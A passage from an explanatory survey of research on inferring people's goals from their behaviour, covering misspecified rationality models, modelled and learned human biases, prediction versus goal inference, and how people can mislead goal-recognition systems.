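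Hong and colleagues prove that when actions can vary continuously, someone could construct a quirk like this for any data set and any model, however small the permitted mismatch, and that it would make the squared error in θ more than half the largest possible. They doubt this would happen in practice, because the quirk has to fall exactly on the actions that the assistant happened to see, and the interval has to be so narrow that the person would hardly ever choose a setting inside it.

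Their main result rules out such quirks by assuming that behaviour is strongly log-concave in θ. Roughly, this means that as θ moves away from the value that best explains an action, the action keeps getting less likely, and does so at an increasing rate. A positive number c sets the minimum for how sharply this happens. Under this assumption:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average policy divergence

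The average policy divergence is the KL divergence between the person's real behaviour and what the model predicts for their true θ, averaged over the situations they encounter. With plenty of data, the true θ fits worse than a perfect model by exactly this divergence, so no other θ can fit better than the true one by more than that. Because of log-concavity, moving a distance d from the estimate, which is the best-fitting θ, worsens the fit by at least c/2 × d². If the divergence is small, the true θ must therefore be close to the estimate.

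Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error. To halve the limit on the error itself, the assistant would have to cut the divergence to a quarter. The kettle habit doesn't contradict this result, because the divergence for someone who wants coffee is 1.6, which isn't small.

Hong and colleagues also derive limits on the divergence when a person misjudges the effects of their actions or is short-sighted. For a short-sighted person the limit is:

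divergence ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × (error in γ) / ((1 − assumed γ) × (1 − person's γ))

So a small error in γ has a limited effect, but the limit can be too high to be useful. With five actions, a largest reward of 3, an assumed γ of 0.98 and a person's γ of 0.97, the limit is 500. In the researchers' own test with roughly those numbers, the squared error in θ couldn't exceed 4 whatever the assistant did. The case for optimism therefore depends more on the experiments than on these formulas.

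In one set of experiments, Hong and colleagues used three small grids where an agent tries to reach a goal worth 3, but can stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1 and may fall into lava on the way. Its moves go in the wrong direction 30% of the time. They simulated people who underestimated this risk and people who were short-sighted, while the assistant assumed they had neither bias and tried to infer what the goal was worth. In all three grids, small divergences between the assumed and simulated people led to small errors in the inferred worth.

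They got similar results with Lunar Lander, a computer game in which the player steers a spacecraft on to a landing pad. The assistant had to infer where the pad was from how the player flew. The simulated players either misjudged how strongly the engines pushed or were still learning the game. The researchers also collected games from 10 people and trained a program to imitate them. These people tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The assistant at first modelled the player as near-optimal, and its estimate of the pad's position improved as the researchers mixed more of this human behaviour into the model.

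The improvement agrees with simulations that Chan, Critch and Dragan published in 2021, but the test was easy. The assistant had to infer only one number, and its model improved by mixing in more and more of an exact copy of the behaviour it was trying to explain. Someone improving a model of a real person has no exact copy to mix in, and may fix one bias while leaving another that used to cancel it out.

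Log-concavity can also fail without strange quirks. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares with a person in the centre. Going up is best for the person if θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6. An observer who sees them go up can't tell whether θ is near 0 or near 10, and a small error in the model could move the estimate from one end of the range to the other. Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relied on their bound in such a case could get a catastrophically wrong answer without knowing it.

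### Why the results seem to conflict

Skalse and Abate warn that very mild errors in the model of human rationality can ruin the inference of a person's goals, while Hong and colleagues find that more accurate models lead to better estimates of those goals. Both can be right because the two groups measure different things.

Hong and colleagues measure the distance between the numbers in the two reward functions. By that measure, someone who values tea 0.01 more than coffee is almost identical to someone who values coffee 0.01 more. Skalse and Abate's measure gives the same pair the maximum disagreement. Conversely, doubling every reward can move the numbers far apart without changing the order of the policies. Hong and colleagues chose their measure because the assistant may later use the reward function in an unknown environment, and some environments turn small differences in reward into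 large differences in outcome. They therefore don't claim that an assistant with a small error in θ will help well.

They also average over the data that a person is likely to produce, whereas Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every possible reward function, which a single bizarre counterexample can break. Their suggestion to look for simple reward functions leads to a less strict guarantee. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the true reward function is simple, the assistant always picks a simple one if it can, and its model is robust among simple ones. The assistant then finds a good enough reward function at least 95% of the time.

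The most important assumption is that only one value of θ fits the behaviour best. Hong and colleagues make this assumption to keep identifiability separate, and admit that it is strong. In the faulty switch example, if the assistant knows that a failed kettle is worth 0, it has only one number left to infer, and its error about the switch changes the answer from 10 to 10.1. Without that knowledge, it could infer −100. Skalse and Abate object that in most real cases many reward functions fit equally well. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for not saying whether log-concavity should usually hold.

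The more hopeful result is the better guide when a designer has already reduced the task to one or two unknown numbers, such as where someone is trying to land. It is much less reassuring when an assistant has to learn everything a person values in their home.

### Options the person never saw

The assistant can also be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because it has flashy packaging and they don't notice the cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packets will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

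The Boltzmann formula divides by a sum over all the available actions, so the assistant has to know what they were. If the person picks something that isn't on the assistant's list, the assistant can tell that the list is wrong and fall back on a safe policy. Freedman and colleagues study the cases where the assistant can't tell. They simulated people choosing routes across grids with lava and a goal, gave a robot the wrong list of possible routes, and compared it with a robot that had the right list. The table shows the average reward lost because of the wrong list. A negative number means the wrong list helped.

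| Error in the robot's list | Best route was available to the person | Best route was only on the robot's list |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out real options | 0.04 | Cannot happen |
| Adds options the person didn't have | −0.04 | 0.23 |
| Does both | −0.001 | 2.06 |

In every category the median loss was zero, because the robot usually ended up with the same policy anyway. When the person could take the best route, the robot's mistaken belief that they also had extra options did no harm on average, because they would have rejected those options if they had been available.

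The figures of 0.04 and −0.04 are equal and opposite because swapping the person's list with the robot's turns a list that is too short into one that is too long, and reverses the sign of the loss. Freedman and colleagues prove that the expected loss is zero if the person would choose the same option from either list and each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse. An average of zero doesn't mean that each mistake is harmless. The robot tended to be overconfident when the list was too short and underconfident when it was too long.

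The worst results came when the robot left out real options and also added a better one that the person didn't have. The largest single loss in this category was 24.7. Suppose someone can have instant coffee or nothing, and takes the instant. The assistant thinks they chose between instant and fresh coffee. It considers two possibilities, which it starts by giving equal probability:

- The person values fresh coffee at 2, instant at 1 and nothing at 0.
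- The person has the opposite tastes, and values fresh coffee at 0, instant at 1 and nothing at 2.

With β = 2 and the correct list of options, the assistant would raise the probability that the person likes coffee to 0.88. With its own list, it lowers the probability to 0.12, because the person seems to have turned down something better. If it had listed all three options, the probability would have stayed at 0.5, so it would have learned nothing instead of concluding the opposite of the truth.

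Freedman and colleagues therefore suggest erring on the side of a longer list, and perhaps checking unlikely combinations with the person. A longer list can still cause losses, such as the 0.23 in the table. The robot in the peanut example had a list that was too long, and it misjudged what the shopper wanted.

Most of the lists in these experiments were random, so the averages don't show how often real people would cause each kind of mistake. Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic bias. Their simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to think of a goal as the end of a journey. The robot assumed the person had also considered a route that avoided the lava and never reached the goal. The person's best route to the goal was long and went through lava, so the robot badly misjudged what they valued.

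## Can an assistant model or learn the ways people go wrong?

The coffee drinker who reaches every morning for the spot where the kettle now stands wouldn't mislead an assistant that knew about the habit. Designers can provide that kind of knowledge by writing known human biases into the assistant's model of behaviour, or the assistant can learn from data how people turn goals into actions. Both approaches also need information beyond behaviour, because behaviour alone can't separate goals from mistakes.

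### Biases as changes to one equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, start from the Bellman equation, which gives the value of a state to someone who acts perfectly:

V(s) = the highest value, over all actions, of the expected (reward + γ × V(next state))

People can go wrong in each part of this calculation, so Chan and colleagues describe a bias by changing the part it affects.

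| Part of the equation | Change | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the highest value | Better actions are only more likely | Boltzmann-rational errors |
| Chances of each next state | Good outcomes seem likelier than they are, or bad ones do | Optimism or pessimism |
| Chances of each next state | The likeliest outcome seems more certain than it is | Illusion of control |
| Reward | Large gains and losses shrink, and losses get a different weight from gains | Prospect bias |
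| Adding reward to future value | Only the best moment counts | Neglect of duration |
| Discounting | The person looks only a few steps ahead, or discounts too steeply | Short-sightedness |

The experiments used simulated people, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check an inference against it. Each of the 20 random problems had ten states and two actions. Three states gave rewards, each with four possible values, so there were 64 possible reward functions. The observer knew the person's bias exactly and applied Bayes' rule to up to 30 steps of behaviour.

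Every bias except prospect bias had some strength at which the biased person revealed more about their reward function than a perfectly rational person did. Moderate optimism revealed the most. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made the inference harder.

A driving simulation shows how a bias can help an observer infer a driver's preferences. A far-sighted driver merges into the gap between two cars whether or not they care much about speed, so the observer learns nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver also merges if they care little about speed, but if they care a lot, they swing off the road to overtake the car in front, without looking far enough ahead to see why that's a bad idea. With four possible preferences, the observer typically gave the true one a probability of about 0.25, no better than a guess, when drivers looked seven steps ahead, and about 0.5 when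 they looked three steps ahead.

The observer benefits only if it knows that the person is short-sighted. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with an observer that assumed everyone was Boltzmann-rational, and it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. In one grid, a person who looks at most four steps ahead goes to a nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further off. The Boltzmann observer infers that the far reward can't be much larger than the near one.

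An observer that knew the kind of bias but not its strength often still did better than one that used the Boltzmann assumption. So did one that mistook a short planning horizon for steep discounting. But each simulated person had only one bias, and the observer knew roughly what it was. Chan and colleagues accept that real people have a mixture of biases, some still undiscovered.

### Temptation and false beliefs

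If an assistant doesn't know which bias a person has, it can try to infer the bias and the goal together. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward loses value quickly at first and then more slowly as the delay grows. A reward d days away counts for 1/(1 + k × d) of its full value, where k is larger for more impatient people.

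With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the person would rather have $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 today and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so they would rather wait the extra day for the $110. When day 30 comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

People differ in whether they foresee their own changes of mind. Evans and colleagues imagine Alice and Beth, who both prefer a vegetarian cafe to a doughnut shop. Alice is "naive" and doesn't foresee that she will change her mind. She takes the shortest route to the cafe, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth is "sophisticated" and foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

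Alice's path reveals more about her preferences than her choice of a doughnut does. Suppose a doughnut is worth 5 to her and k = 1 per step. At the start, one branch of the doughnut shop is three steps away, and the cafe is six steps away in a different direction. The doughnut is then worth 5/4 = 1.25 to her, and the cafe is worth a seventh of its full value. She sets out for the cafe, so its full value must be above 8.75. Two steps from the cafe, she passes a second branch of the shop. The doughnut is now worth 5 and the cafe a third of its full value. She gives in and chooses the doughnut, so the cafe's full value must be below 15. She prefers the cafe, but not strongly enough to pass the second branch without stopping.

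In another example, someone goes to the doughnut shop twice and the cafe once. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that this person prefers the cafe, whereas a model that leaves out temptation infers that they prefer doughnuts and treats the cafe visit as random error. A probability of 0.59 is close to even, which seems about right after three meals. It depends on the priors, and rises if they make very random behaviour less likely.

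False beliefs add further explanations. If a noodle shop near Beth's longer route is closed, she may have taken that route to avoid doughnuts, or because she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. The model gives a probability to each explanation, but choosing between them requires evidence about what Beth believed.

Evans and colleagues also asked 120 people to rate explanations of the two paths, after showing them earlier trips that suggested a preference for the cafe. On average, they rated giving in to temptation highest as an explanation of Alice's path, and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. People therefore recognise these biases in others, at least when someone lists them as possible explanations.

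An assistant can consider only the biases its designers thought of. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of someone who keeps forgetting their passwords and resetting them. A system whose model doesn't account for forgetting might infer that this person likes resetting passwords.

### Planning a few steps at a time

People make mistakes even when they have accurate beliefs and no temptations, because planning is hard. The Boltzmann-rational model leaves this out, because its random errors come only when the person acts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, whose observer could tell that a player wanted a blue gem from a plan that had already failed, put most of the randomness into the planning instead. They model a person as someone who works like this:

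1. The person decides how many situations to think through before acting. The model draws this number at random, with very short and very long searches both unlikely.
2. They search for a plan, usually exploring the situations that look cheapest. The estimated cost of a situation is the cost of getting there plus a rough guess at the cost of going on to the goal. The chance of exploring it next is proportional to exp(−estimated cost / noise).
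3. If they run out of thinking time before reaching the goal, they settle for a partial plan that ends at the last situation they explored.
4. They follow this plan, and think again only when it runs out or something unexpected happens.

The rough guess is one source of failed plans, because it might measure only the distance to a gem and ignore locked doors.

Sequential Inverse Plan Search, the method Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built on this model, starts with hypotheses that each pair a possible goal with a plan. Whenever the person does something, the method extends only the plans that have run out. It then gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the new observation and less to the rest. If a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, the method drops the weak ones and copies the strong ones. It can also try variations, such as a goal close to where the person is now, or a new plan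 from the point where an old one stopped matching the person's actions. A goal's probability is its share of the total weight.

Someone might boil the kettle, find the tea tin empty and only then go to the hall for the spare tin. We would expect this from a person who wants tea but planned only as far as the kettle. The trip to the hall is therefore further evidence that they want tea, even though a good planner would have fetched the tin first.

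Extending plans only when necessary also saves a lot of calculation, whereas the usual Bayesian version of IRL works out the value of every action for every goal in advance. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when the person was halfway along their path. In the last column, IRL was given all the paths beforehand, an advantage it couldn't have in live use.

| Task | Possible goals | Sequential Inverse Plan Search | Bayesian IRL | Bayesian IRL, shown the paths beforehand |
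|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving a taxi | 3 | 56% | 42% | 44% |
| Maze with doors, keys and gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 60% |
| Spelling words with blocks | 5 | 84% | 49% | 80% |
| Attacking computer servers | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

In the maze and on the servers, ordinary IRL did no better than chance because its calculations hadn't converged in the time allowed. These results are therefore stronger evidence for the new method's speed than for its account of human error. The simulated people who made mistakes in this test also planned exactly as the method assumes.

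Two small pilot studies with people test the account of error more directly. In the first, eight people watched ten paths through the maze and judged which gem the player wanted. Their judgments correlated at 0.89 with the new method and 0.51 with IRL, even though IRL had access to the paths beforehand. On one path, the player turns back to fetch a second key needed only for the blue gem. People then judged blue to be the more likely goal, but IRL still rated yellow higher, because the Boltzmann formula treats undoing a few steps as an ordinary slip. In the second study, five people played the tasks. Three quarters of the way through, the method ranked their true goal first 79% of the time in the maze and 73% of the time with the blocks.

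### Wrong goals and slips of the hand

People can also plan well for the wrong thing, or do something they didn't plan. *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds both kinds of mistake to this model. At each step, the person has a small chance of swapping their goal for a similar one, such as spelling "paer" instead of "pear", and a similar chance of later correcting the mistake. They also have a small chance of doing something at random instead of the next action in their plan.

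Alanqary and colleagues compared the model with people's judgments in the maze and in the word-spelling task, using 16 paths in each. After exclusions, 18 people judged the maze and 27 the words. The correlation between the model and people's judgments was 0.87 for the maze and 0.86 for the words.

In one maze, the player wastes a key on the first of two doors that lead to the red gem, and can no longer reach it. At that point, people became confident that the player wanted red. The Boltzmann model instead lowered the probability of red and raised that of yellow, the only gem the player could still get without a key. When a player spelled "paer", people guessed "pear", but the Boltzmann model assigned a higher probability to "reap", because "reap" takes fewer moves to reach from "paer".

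The fuller model wasn't always the best. When the only mistakes in the maze were slips, simpler models that allowed only for slips fitted slightly better. With the blocks, the Boltzmann model did well on short-sighted plans, probably because the player needed to undo only one or two moves. Alanqary and colleagues had also designed the paths to contain the kinds of mistake in their model. They fitted the model's settings to the same human judgments, though it still fitted well with most of the other settings they tried.

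Some participants also judged whether the player had made a mistake. They noticed 81% of the mistakes in the maze and 70% of those with the blocks, but correctly identified slips only 20% of the time. So people don't have to name an error to infer the player's goal despite it. This makes it harder to write a model by asking people what errors they allow for.

Even with this model, the assistant would misinterpret the kettle habit, because the model treats slips as random and occasional, and a habit is neither. Someone would have to add habits to the list of errors the model covers, and then any other kinds it leaves out.

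### Learning the planner from data

The alternative is to learn the planner without specifying any biases in advance. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) tried this with a neural network whose structure imitates step-by-step planning. The network takes in an environment and a reward function and outputs a policy. The policy changes smoothly with the reward, so the method can also work backwards, adjusting the reward until the policy matches what the person did.

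No amount of behaviour is enough to infer a person's goals without assumptions, so Shah and colleagues looked for weak ones. They first assume that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This still leaves open whether the person is pursuing a reward or planning perfectly to avoid it, so they add one of two further assumptions, with a separate algorithm for each.

The first algorithm assumes that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks. It trains the network on those tasks so that the network learns the person's biases. It then keeps the network fixed and infers the rewards in the other tasks.

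The second method assumes that the person is close to optimal. It trains the network on simulated perfect planners, then uses the network to make a first estimate of the rewards. It then adjusts the network and the rewards together to match the person's real behaviour. Starting from a perfect planner makes the method less likely to produce explanations in which the person is trying to fail.

They tested both on 12 kinds of simulated people moving around grids with seven rewarding or harmful squares. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged risks, and some, like Alice, gave in to temptation. Half of the 12 kinds also chose their actions with Boltzmann noise. The table shows how much of the possible reward an assistant would get if it planned perfectly for the rewards it had inferred.

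| Simulated person | Exact planner, assumes near-perfect behaviour | Network, assumes Boltzmann-rational behaviour | Network, learns from known rewards | Network, learns from a near-optimal start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 98% | 74% | 87% | 89% |
| Naive about temptation | 96% | 74% | 91% | 88% |
| Noisy | 9% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Noisy and naive | 48% | 77% | 99% | 76% |
| Average of all 12 | 72% | 80% | 90% | 86% |

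The networks that learned the person's biases outperformed the one that assumed Boltzmann-rational behaviour by 6 to 10 percentage points on average. But any network only approximates planning, and when the person planned perfectly, the approximation performed about 10 points worse than an exact calculation. Shah and colleagues conclude that the loss from the approximation outweighs the benefit of learning the biases.

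That conclusion holds when people's errors are systematic but not random. When people's behaviour was noisy, the learned planners did much better than the exact planner, whose assumption of near-perfect behaviour was badly wrong. An exact planner that also allowed for noise might have done best, but the comparison doesn't include one.

The test also limited the harm from systematic biases. A person who takes a foolish route but ends on the best square still shows the assistant where it is, and the assistant only has to go there and stay. Shah and colleagues used 8,000 demonstrations, far more than an assistant could collect from one person making breakfast.

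### Learning from behaviour with known goals

If someone has already recorded what a person does when pursuing each goal, the assistant can skip the planner and compare new behaviour with the records. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of someone who can walk to the grocery shop by two equally short routes, north then east or east then north. They always start by going north, because that route passes through a park. One day they leave home heading east, which is also the way to work. A system that only looks for short routes rates both destinations equally likely, but one with records of the person's earlier walks infers that they are going to work.

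GRAIL learns a separate policy for each goal by imitating demonstrations of people pursuing that goal. Given part of a new path, it compares each action with the one each policy would have taken, and picks the goal whose policy gives the smallest average squared difference. This step is fast because it needs no planning.

Elhadad and colleagues report F1 scores, which combine the share of a method's answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. In a small grid with two goals and a preferred route to each, all three versions of GRAIL scored 1 after seeing 20% to 40% of the path. A competing method that had learned its policies by trial and error scored between 0.3 and 0.5, about what guessing would achieve.

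The gains were smaller when the simulated person wasted moves by turning around before every action. With six possible goals and 30% of the path visible, the best version of GRAIL scored 0.84 and the rival 0.57. With 10% visible, the scores were 0.47 and 0.31. With two goals and 10% visible, the rival scored slightly higher, at 0.83 to GRAIL's 0.80. Each goal had only seven demonstrations for training and three for testing, so small differences mean little.

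The comparison shows how useful it is to train on a person's quirks beforehand, because GRAIL was trained on the same quirks that appeared in the test and the rival method wasn't. GRAIL also needs a complete list of goals, and Elhadad and colleagues tested it only on simulated agents in environments that didn't change.

GRAIL mainly needs somebody to label each demonstration with the true goal, much as Shah and colleagues' first algorithm needs known rewards. With reliable labels, GRAIL could handle the kettle habit correctly by learning that the person reaches for the same spot whether they want tea or coffee. It would then not treat a reach for that spot as evidence for either drink.

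However, reliable labels are hard to get from behaviour. If the assistant labels each morning by what the person ends up drinking, it will record that they wanted tea even when they reached for the kettle by habit, shrugged and drank the tea anyway. It will then learn the mistake as if it were the goal.

Researchers can learn people's goals by asking them, if they answer honestly and know what they want. Researchers can also assign people a goal, but people may make different mistakes on an assigned task than when pursuing their own goals. Shah and colleagues raise a similar problem with their first assumption, since people have rules of thumb that apply only to particular tasks. Kim and colleagues describe another approach, ranking imperfect demonstrations from worst to best. This takes less work than labelling every goal, but the ranker has to know what counts as better.

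Labels can also go out of date. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) notes that earlier methods for learning people's errors assume that a person's policy never changes. The coffee drinker may lose the habit within a month, and reaching for the kettle would then really suggest tea.

### Does better prediction mean better inference?

Without labels, an assistant can still check whether it correctly predicts what the person does next, and prediction methods are improving. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats everyday behaviour as a script, such as waiting for the green light and then crossing. In its method, ROTE, a language model reads a record of someone's actions and writes many short Python programs that could have produced them. Each program predicts one action at every step. ROTE gives that action a high probability and divides the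 remainder among the other possible actions, then uses Bayes' rule to weight the programs by how well they fit the record. It combines the best programs to predict the next action.

Ten people acted out scripts in a grid world, such as patrolling the edge or collecting blocks of one colour, and 25 others tried to predict what such players would do next. Overall, ROTE predicted the players' actions as accurately as the human predictors did. It also beat several other programs, including one that inferred goals and beliefs before predicting. People were better on some tasks, such as predicting a player who was moving all the pink blocks to a corner. Jha and colleagues suggest that stronger language models might be needed to close that gap. The ones they used had 8 to 16 billion parameters, which was small even in 2025. The test also suited ROTE because the players were following scripts, which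 is what ROTE looks for.

For the coffee drinker, ROTE might write a program that goes to the old coffee corner every morning and picks up whatever is there. This program would correctly predict what the person does nearly every morning, and would probably still do so if someone replaced the kettle with a toaster. But nothing in the program refers to coffee, so an assistant using it could predict where the person would reach but not work out which drink to make. Jha and colleagues say that their method predicts actions, not goals or beliefs.

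Shah and colleagues showed experimentally how much prediction and inference can differ. They tried a version of their second algorithm without the near-optimal start, so that it could choose any planner and rewards that fitted the behaviour. They then moved the walls in the grids and tested how well each method predicted a perfect planner's actions.

| Method | Correct predictions after the walls moved | Share of possible reward from the inferred goal |
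|---|---|---|
| Network without a near-optimal start | 72% | 3% |
| Network with a near-optimal start | 64% | 89% |
| Exact planner | 26% | 98% |

The method that inferred the goal best was the worst at predicting what the person would do, and the best predictor was almost useless for inferring the goal. The prediction scores are somewhat misleading, because a person often has several equally good moves, and a method that has inferred the goal correctly can still predict one the person didn't choose. Even so, the first row shows that a method can predict well in new surroundings while inferring almost nothing about what the person wants.

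This is consistent with Hong and colleagues' finding about better models, because that finding concerns predictions made from the person's true goal. The network in the first row could pair a wrong goal with a wrong planner, so that the two errors cancelled out in its predictions. An assistant can check its ordinary predictions by watching the person, but checking predictions made from the true goal requires someone to know that goal.

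Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day and wishes they could stop. A model in which this person likes smoking will correctly predict that they will smoke tomorrow. But an assistant that relied on this model would buy them more cigarettes, when they might prefer help quitting.

Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the predictions that seem most closely tied to what the person values. For the coffee drinker, one test is to bring tea and coffee to the table on a tray. The old spot no longer matters, so someone who wants coffee will probably take it. The assistant would learn more from that single choice than from another year of watching the person reach for the kettle. But somebody has to suspect a habit before they can set up the test.

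## What if the person misleads the observer?

An assistant can learn whether someone prefers tea or coffee by offering both, but only if the person takes the one they prefer. A person who knows that the assistant will learn from the choice may take the other one.

Goal recognition systems usually assume keyhole recognition, in which the person acts as if nobody were watching. *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) lists two other kinds. In intended recognition, the person tries to make their goal plain, as people do when they teach. In adversarial recognition, they try to hide their goal or suggest a false one. All three can look identical to an observer. Someone who reaches for the kettle may be making tea as usual, showing the observer that they want tea, or pretending to want it.

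An "adversarial" person may mislead an assistant without being hostile or having anything to be ashamed of. Someone planning a surprise party may hide what they are shopping for. A customer may pretend not to care about a sofa so that the shop's assistant doesn't raise the price. In a shared house, someone who wants the robot's help first may act as if their job is more urgent than it is. Someone who knows that a music service learns from what they play may skip a song they like to avoid a week of similar ones.

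### Hiding a destination

Most research on misleading an observer concerns someone walking to a place they want to keep secret. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) summarises an influential account of this that Masters and Sardina published in 2017. The observer is an ordinary goal recogniser that doesn't expect deception. A step deceives the observer if, after it, some other goal looks at least as likely as the true one. Every path has a last deceptive point, which may be the starting point, and after it the true goal looks the most likely.

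Suppose a kitchen floor is divided into squares, and a person can move one square forwards, backwards, left or right at each step. From the door, the tea cupboard is six squares ahead and four to the left, and the coffee cupboard is six ahead and four to the right. Each is 10 steps from the door, and they are 8 steps apart. The observer sees every step and starts with equal priors. It can then use a simple formula from Masters, Gallagher and colleagues, in *Generation of Suspicious Behaviour*:

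Pr(goal) ∝ exp(distance from the door to the goal − distance from here to the goal)

One step to the left puts the person a step closer to the tea and a step further from the coffee, so the probability that they want tea rises to 0.88. Here are three routes for someone who wants tea.

| Route | Total steps | Highest probability of coffee | Steps left at the last deceptive point |
|---|---|---|---|
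| Left, then ahead | 10 | 0.50 | 10 |
| Ahead, then left | 10 | 0.50 | 4 |
| Two steps right, ahead, then left | 14 | 0.98 | 4 |

The second route hides the goal for six steps at no extra cost. The third does more, because it makes the observer almost certain of the wrong goal, but it takes four extra steps and gets the person no closer to the tea before the truth comes out. No route could. The cupboards are 8 steps apart, so anyone less than 4 steps from the tea is more than 4 from the coffee. In general, with two goals, the true goal must be the likeliest once the person is closer to it than this radius:

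radius = (distance between the goals + distance from start to true goal − distance from start to other goal) / 2

If the door were two squares further to the right, the tea would be 12 steps away and the coffee 8. The radius would be 6 for tea and 2 for coffee, so someone who wanted coffee could hide that goal until they were two steps away. Further detours inside the radius are pointless, so the person may as well go straight to the goal, and an assistant has only those last steps as warning.

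### When behaviour stops making sense

Suppose the person steps left from the door, then twice steps back and left again. Masters and Sardina show that the cost-difference method of Ramírez and Geffner produces a more confident inference after this backtracking, although most onlookers would become less sure what the person was doing.

After the first step left, reaching the tea still takes no more steps than it would by another route, while reaching the coffee takes two more. At β = 1 the likelihoods are 1/(1 + e⁰) = 0.5 and 1/(1 + e²) = 0.12, which gives tea a probability of 0.81. The pacing adds four steps to both. The likelihoods fall to 0.018 and 0.0025, but tea's probability rises to 0.88. This happens because the 1 in the denominator holds down the leading goal's likelihood when there are few extra steps, but hardly matters when there are many. Masters and Sardina prove that the same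 effect occurs whenever wasted effort adds the same amount to every goal's path cost. They find a different fault in a rival method that uses the ratio of two path costs instead of the difference. As the person wastes more steps, that method increasingly favours the goal furthest from the start.

Their remedy is to remove the 1 and lower β as the behaviour becomes less rational. They measure rationality like this:

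rationality = highest value, over all goals, of (cost of the best plan / cost of the best plan that fits the observations)

The best plan for tea takes 10 steps, and the best one that includes the pacing takes 14, so rationality is 10/14, or about 0.71. In their examples, β is this number squared, or about 0.51. The probability that the goal is tea then falls from 0.88 before the pacing to 0.74 after it.

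Masters and Sardina compare the methods on two paths across a grid with three goals. On one path, a walker sets off towards a goal and then keeps looping back to the same square. After ten loops, the standard method with β = 0.1 has raised the leading goal's probability from 0.42 to 0.48, while the new method has lowered it from 0.98 to 0.34, about the same as for the other two goals. On the other path, the walker zigzags. The standard method with β = 1 gives one goal a probability of 0.98 and, about six steps later, another more than 0.99. The new method gives those goals 0.63 and 0.60.

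The new method always ranks the goals in the same order as the old one, so it corrects overconfidence but not a wrong answer. It also detects only behaviour that is inefficient for every goal on the list. Someone who takes two steps right and then walks ahead is on an efficient route to the coffee, so rationality stays at 1 and the method gives coffee a probability of 0.98 until the person turns back. A low rationality score doesn't show that the person is hiding anything either. They may be drunk or on the phone, or they may find some routes harder than the observer assumes.

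### Beliefs that outlast the evidence

The last deceptive point is a limit on fooling an observer that remembers everything and weighs it correctly. People do neither, so in *Extended Goal Recognition*, Masters, Kirley and Smith (2021) try to predict what a fallible observer will believe, whether or not it is true.

Their observer uses its latest estimate as the prior for the next one, and gives new evidence more weight when the person's last move was the one it expected. The formula still scores the whole remembered path at every step, so it counts the early moves repeatedly. This is statistically incorrect, but the aim is to imitate confirmation bias, the tendency to keep believing what one already believes.

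In one example, an observer sees every step as a walker zigzags between two goals and finally goes to a third, which is the true goal. When the walker arrives, a standard recogniser with β = 0.1 gives the third goal a probability of 0.49, well ahead of the others. The extended model gives it 0.04, and gives 0.96 to the goal the walker first seemed to be heading for.

The model also limits the observer's attention and memory. When several things happen at once, the observer remembers only one, and favours events that are striking or fit a plan it already has in mind. Somebody could fetch the teabags unnoticed while a friend made a show of grinding coffee. Masters, Kirley and Smith compare this to a magic trick. Older observations also fade, and an observer that has forgotten where the person started cannot tell a detour from a direct route.

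All these numbers come from worked examples, which show that such beliefs are possible but not how often people hold them. An AI assistant needn't share the weaknesses, but it would develop the first one if it kept treating its own earlier conclusions as new evidence.

### Testing deception on programs and people

Liu and colleagues built two kinds of deceptive walker and tested them on a standard recogniser and on people. The ambiguous walker makes progress towards its real destination while keeping the other possible destinations as plausible as it can. The erratic walker gives some weight to moves that make little sense for any destination.

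Each path's score was the probability of the most likely false destination minus that of the true one, averaged over the path. Honest walkers scored −0.24 with the recogniser, ambiguous ones −0.16, and erratic ones −0.13 or −0.01, depending on how erratic they were. So even with the most deceptive walkers, the recogniser on average rated the true destination about as likely as the top false one. The most erratic walker sometimes took more than four times as many steps as an honest one.

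The 69 human participants were warned that the walker might be hiding its destination. They saw the first 25%, 50% or 75% of a path and estimated how likely each destination was. After 25%, they did little better than chance. They were less accurate than the recogniser even about honest walkers. Early on, when the walker was going straight to its true destination, they rated a false one as more likely, on average. Liu and colleagues suggest that participants suspected a bluff. That may be right, but the study had no unwarned group for comparison, and people may just find it hard to judge the shortest way round a set of obstacles.

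### Hiding a reward function

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can draw on many days of behaviour, so a single misleading detour isn't enough to defeat it. In *Preserving the Privacy of Reward Functions in MDPs through Deception*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) prove that acting more randomly doesn't defeat it either. They consider someone who acts as randomly as possible while still getting some minimum average reward, such as a ranger who varies patrols to hide the animals' location from poachers. An observer that knows the resulting policy and uses maximum-causal-entropy IRL still ranks all policies correctly, however low the minimum, unless the person acts completely at random.

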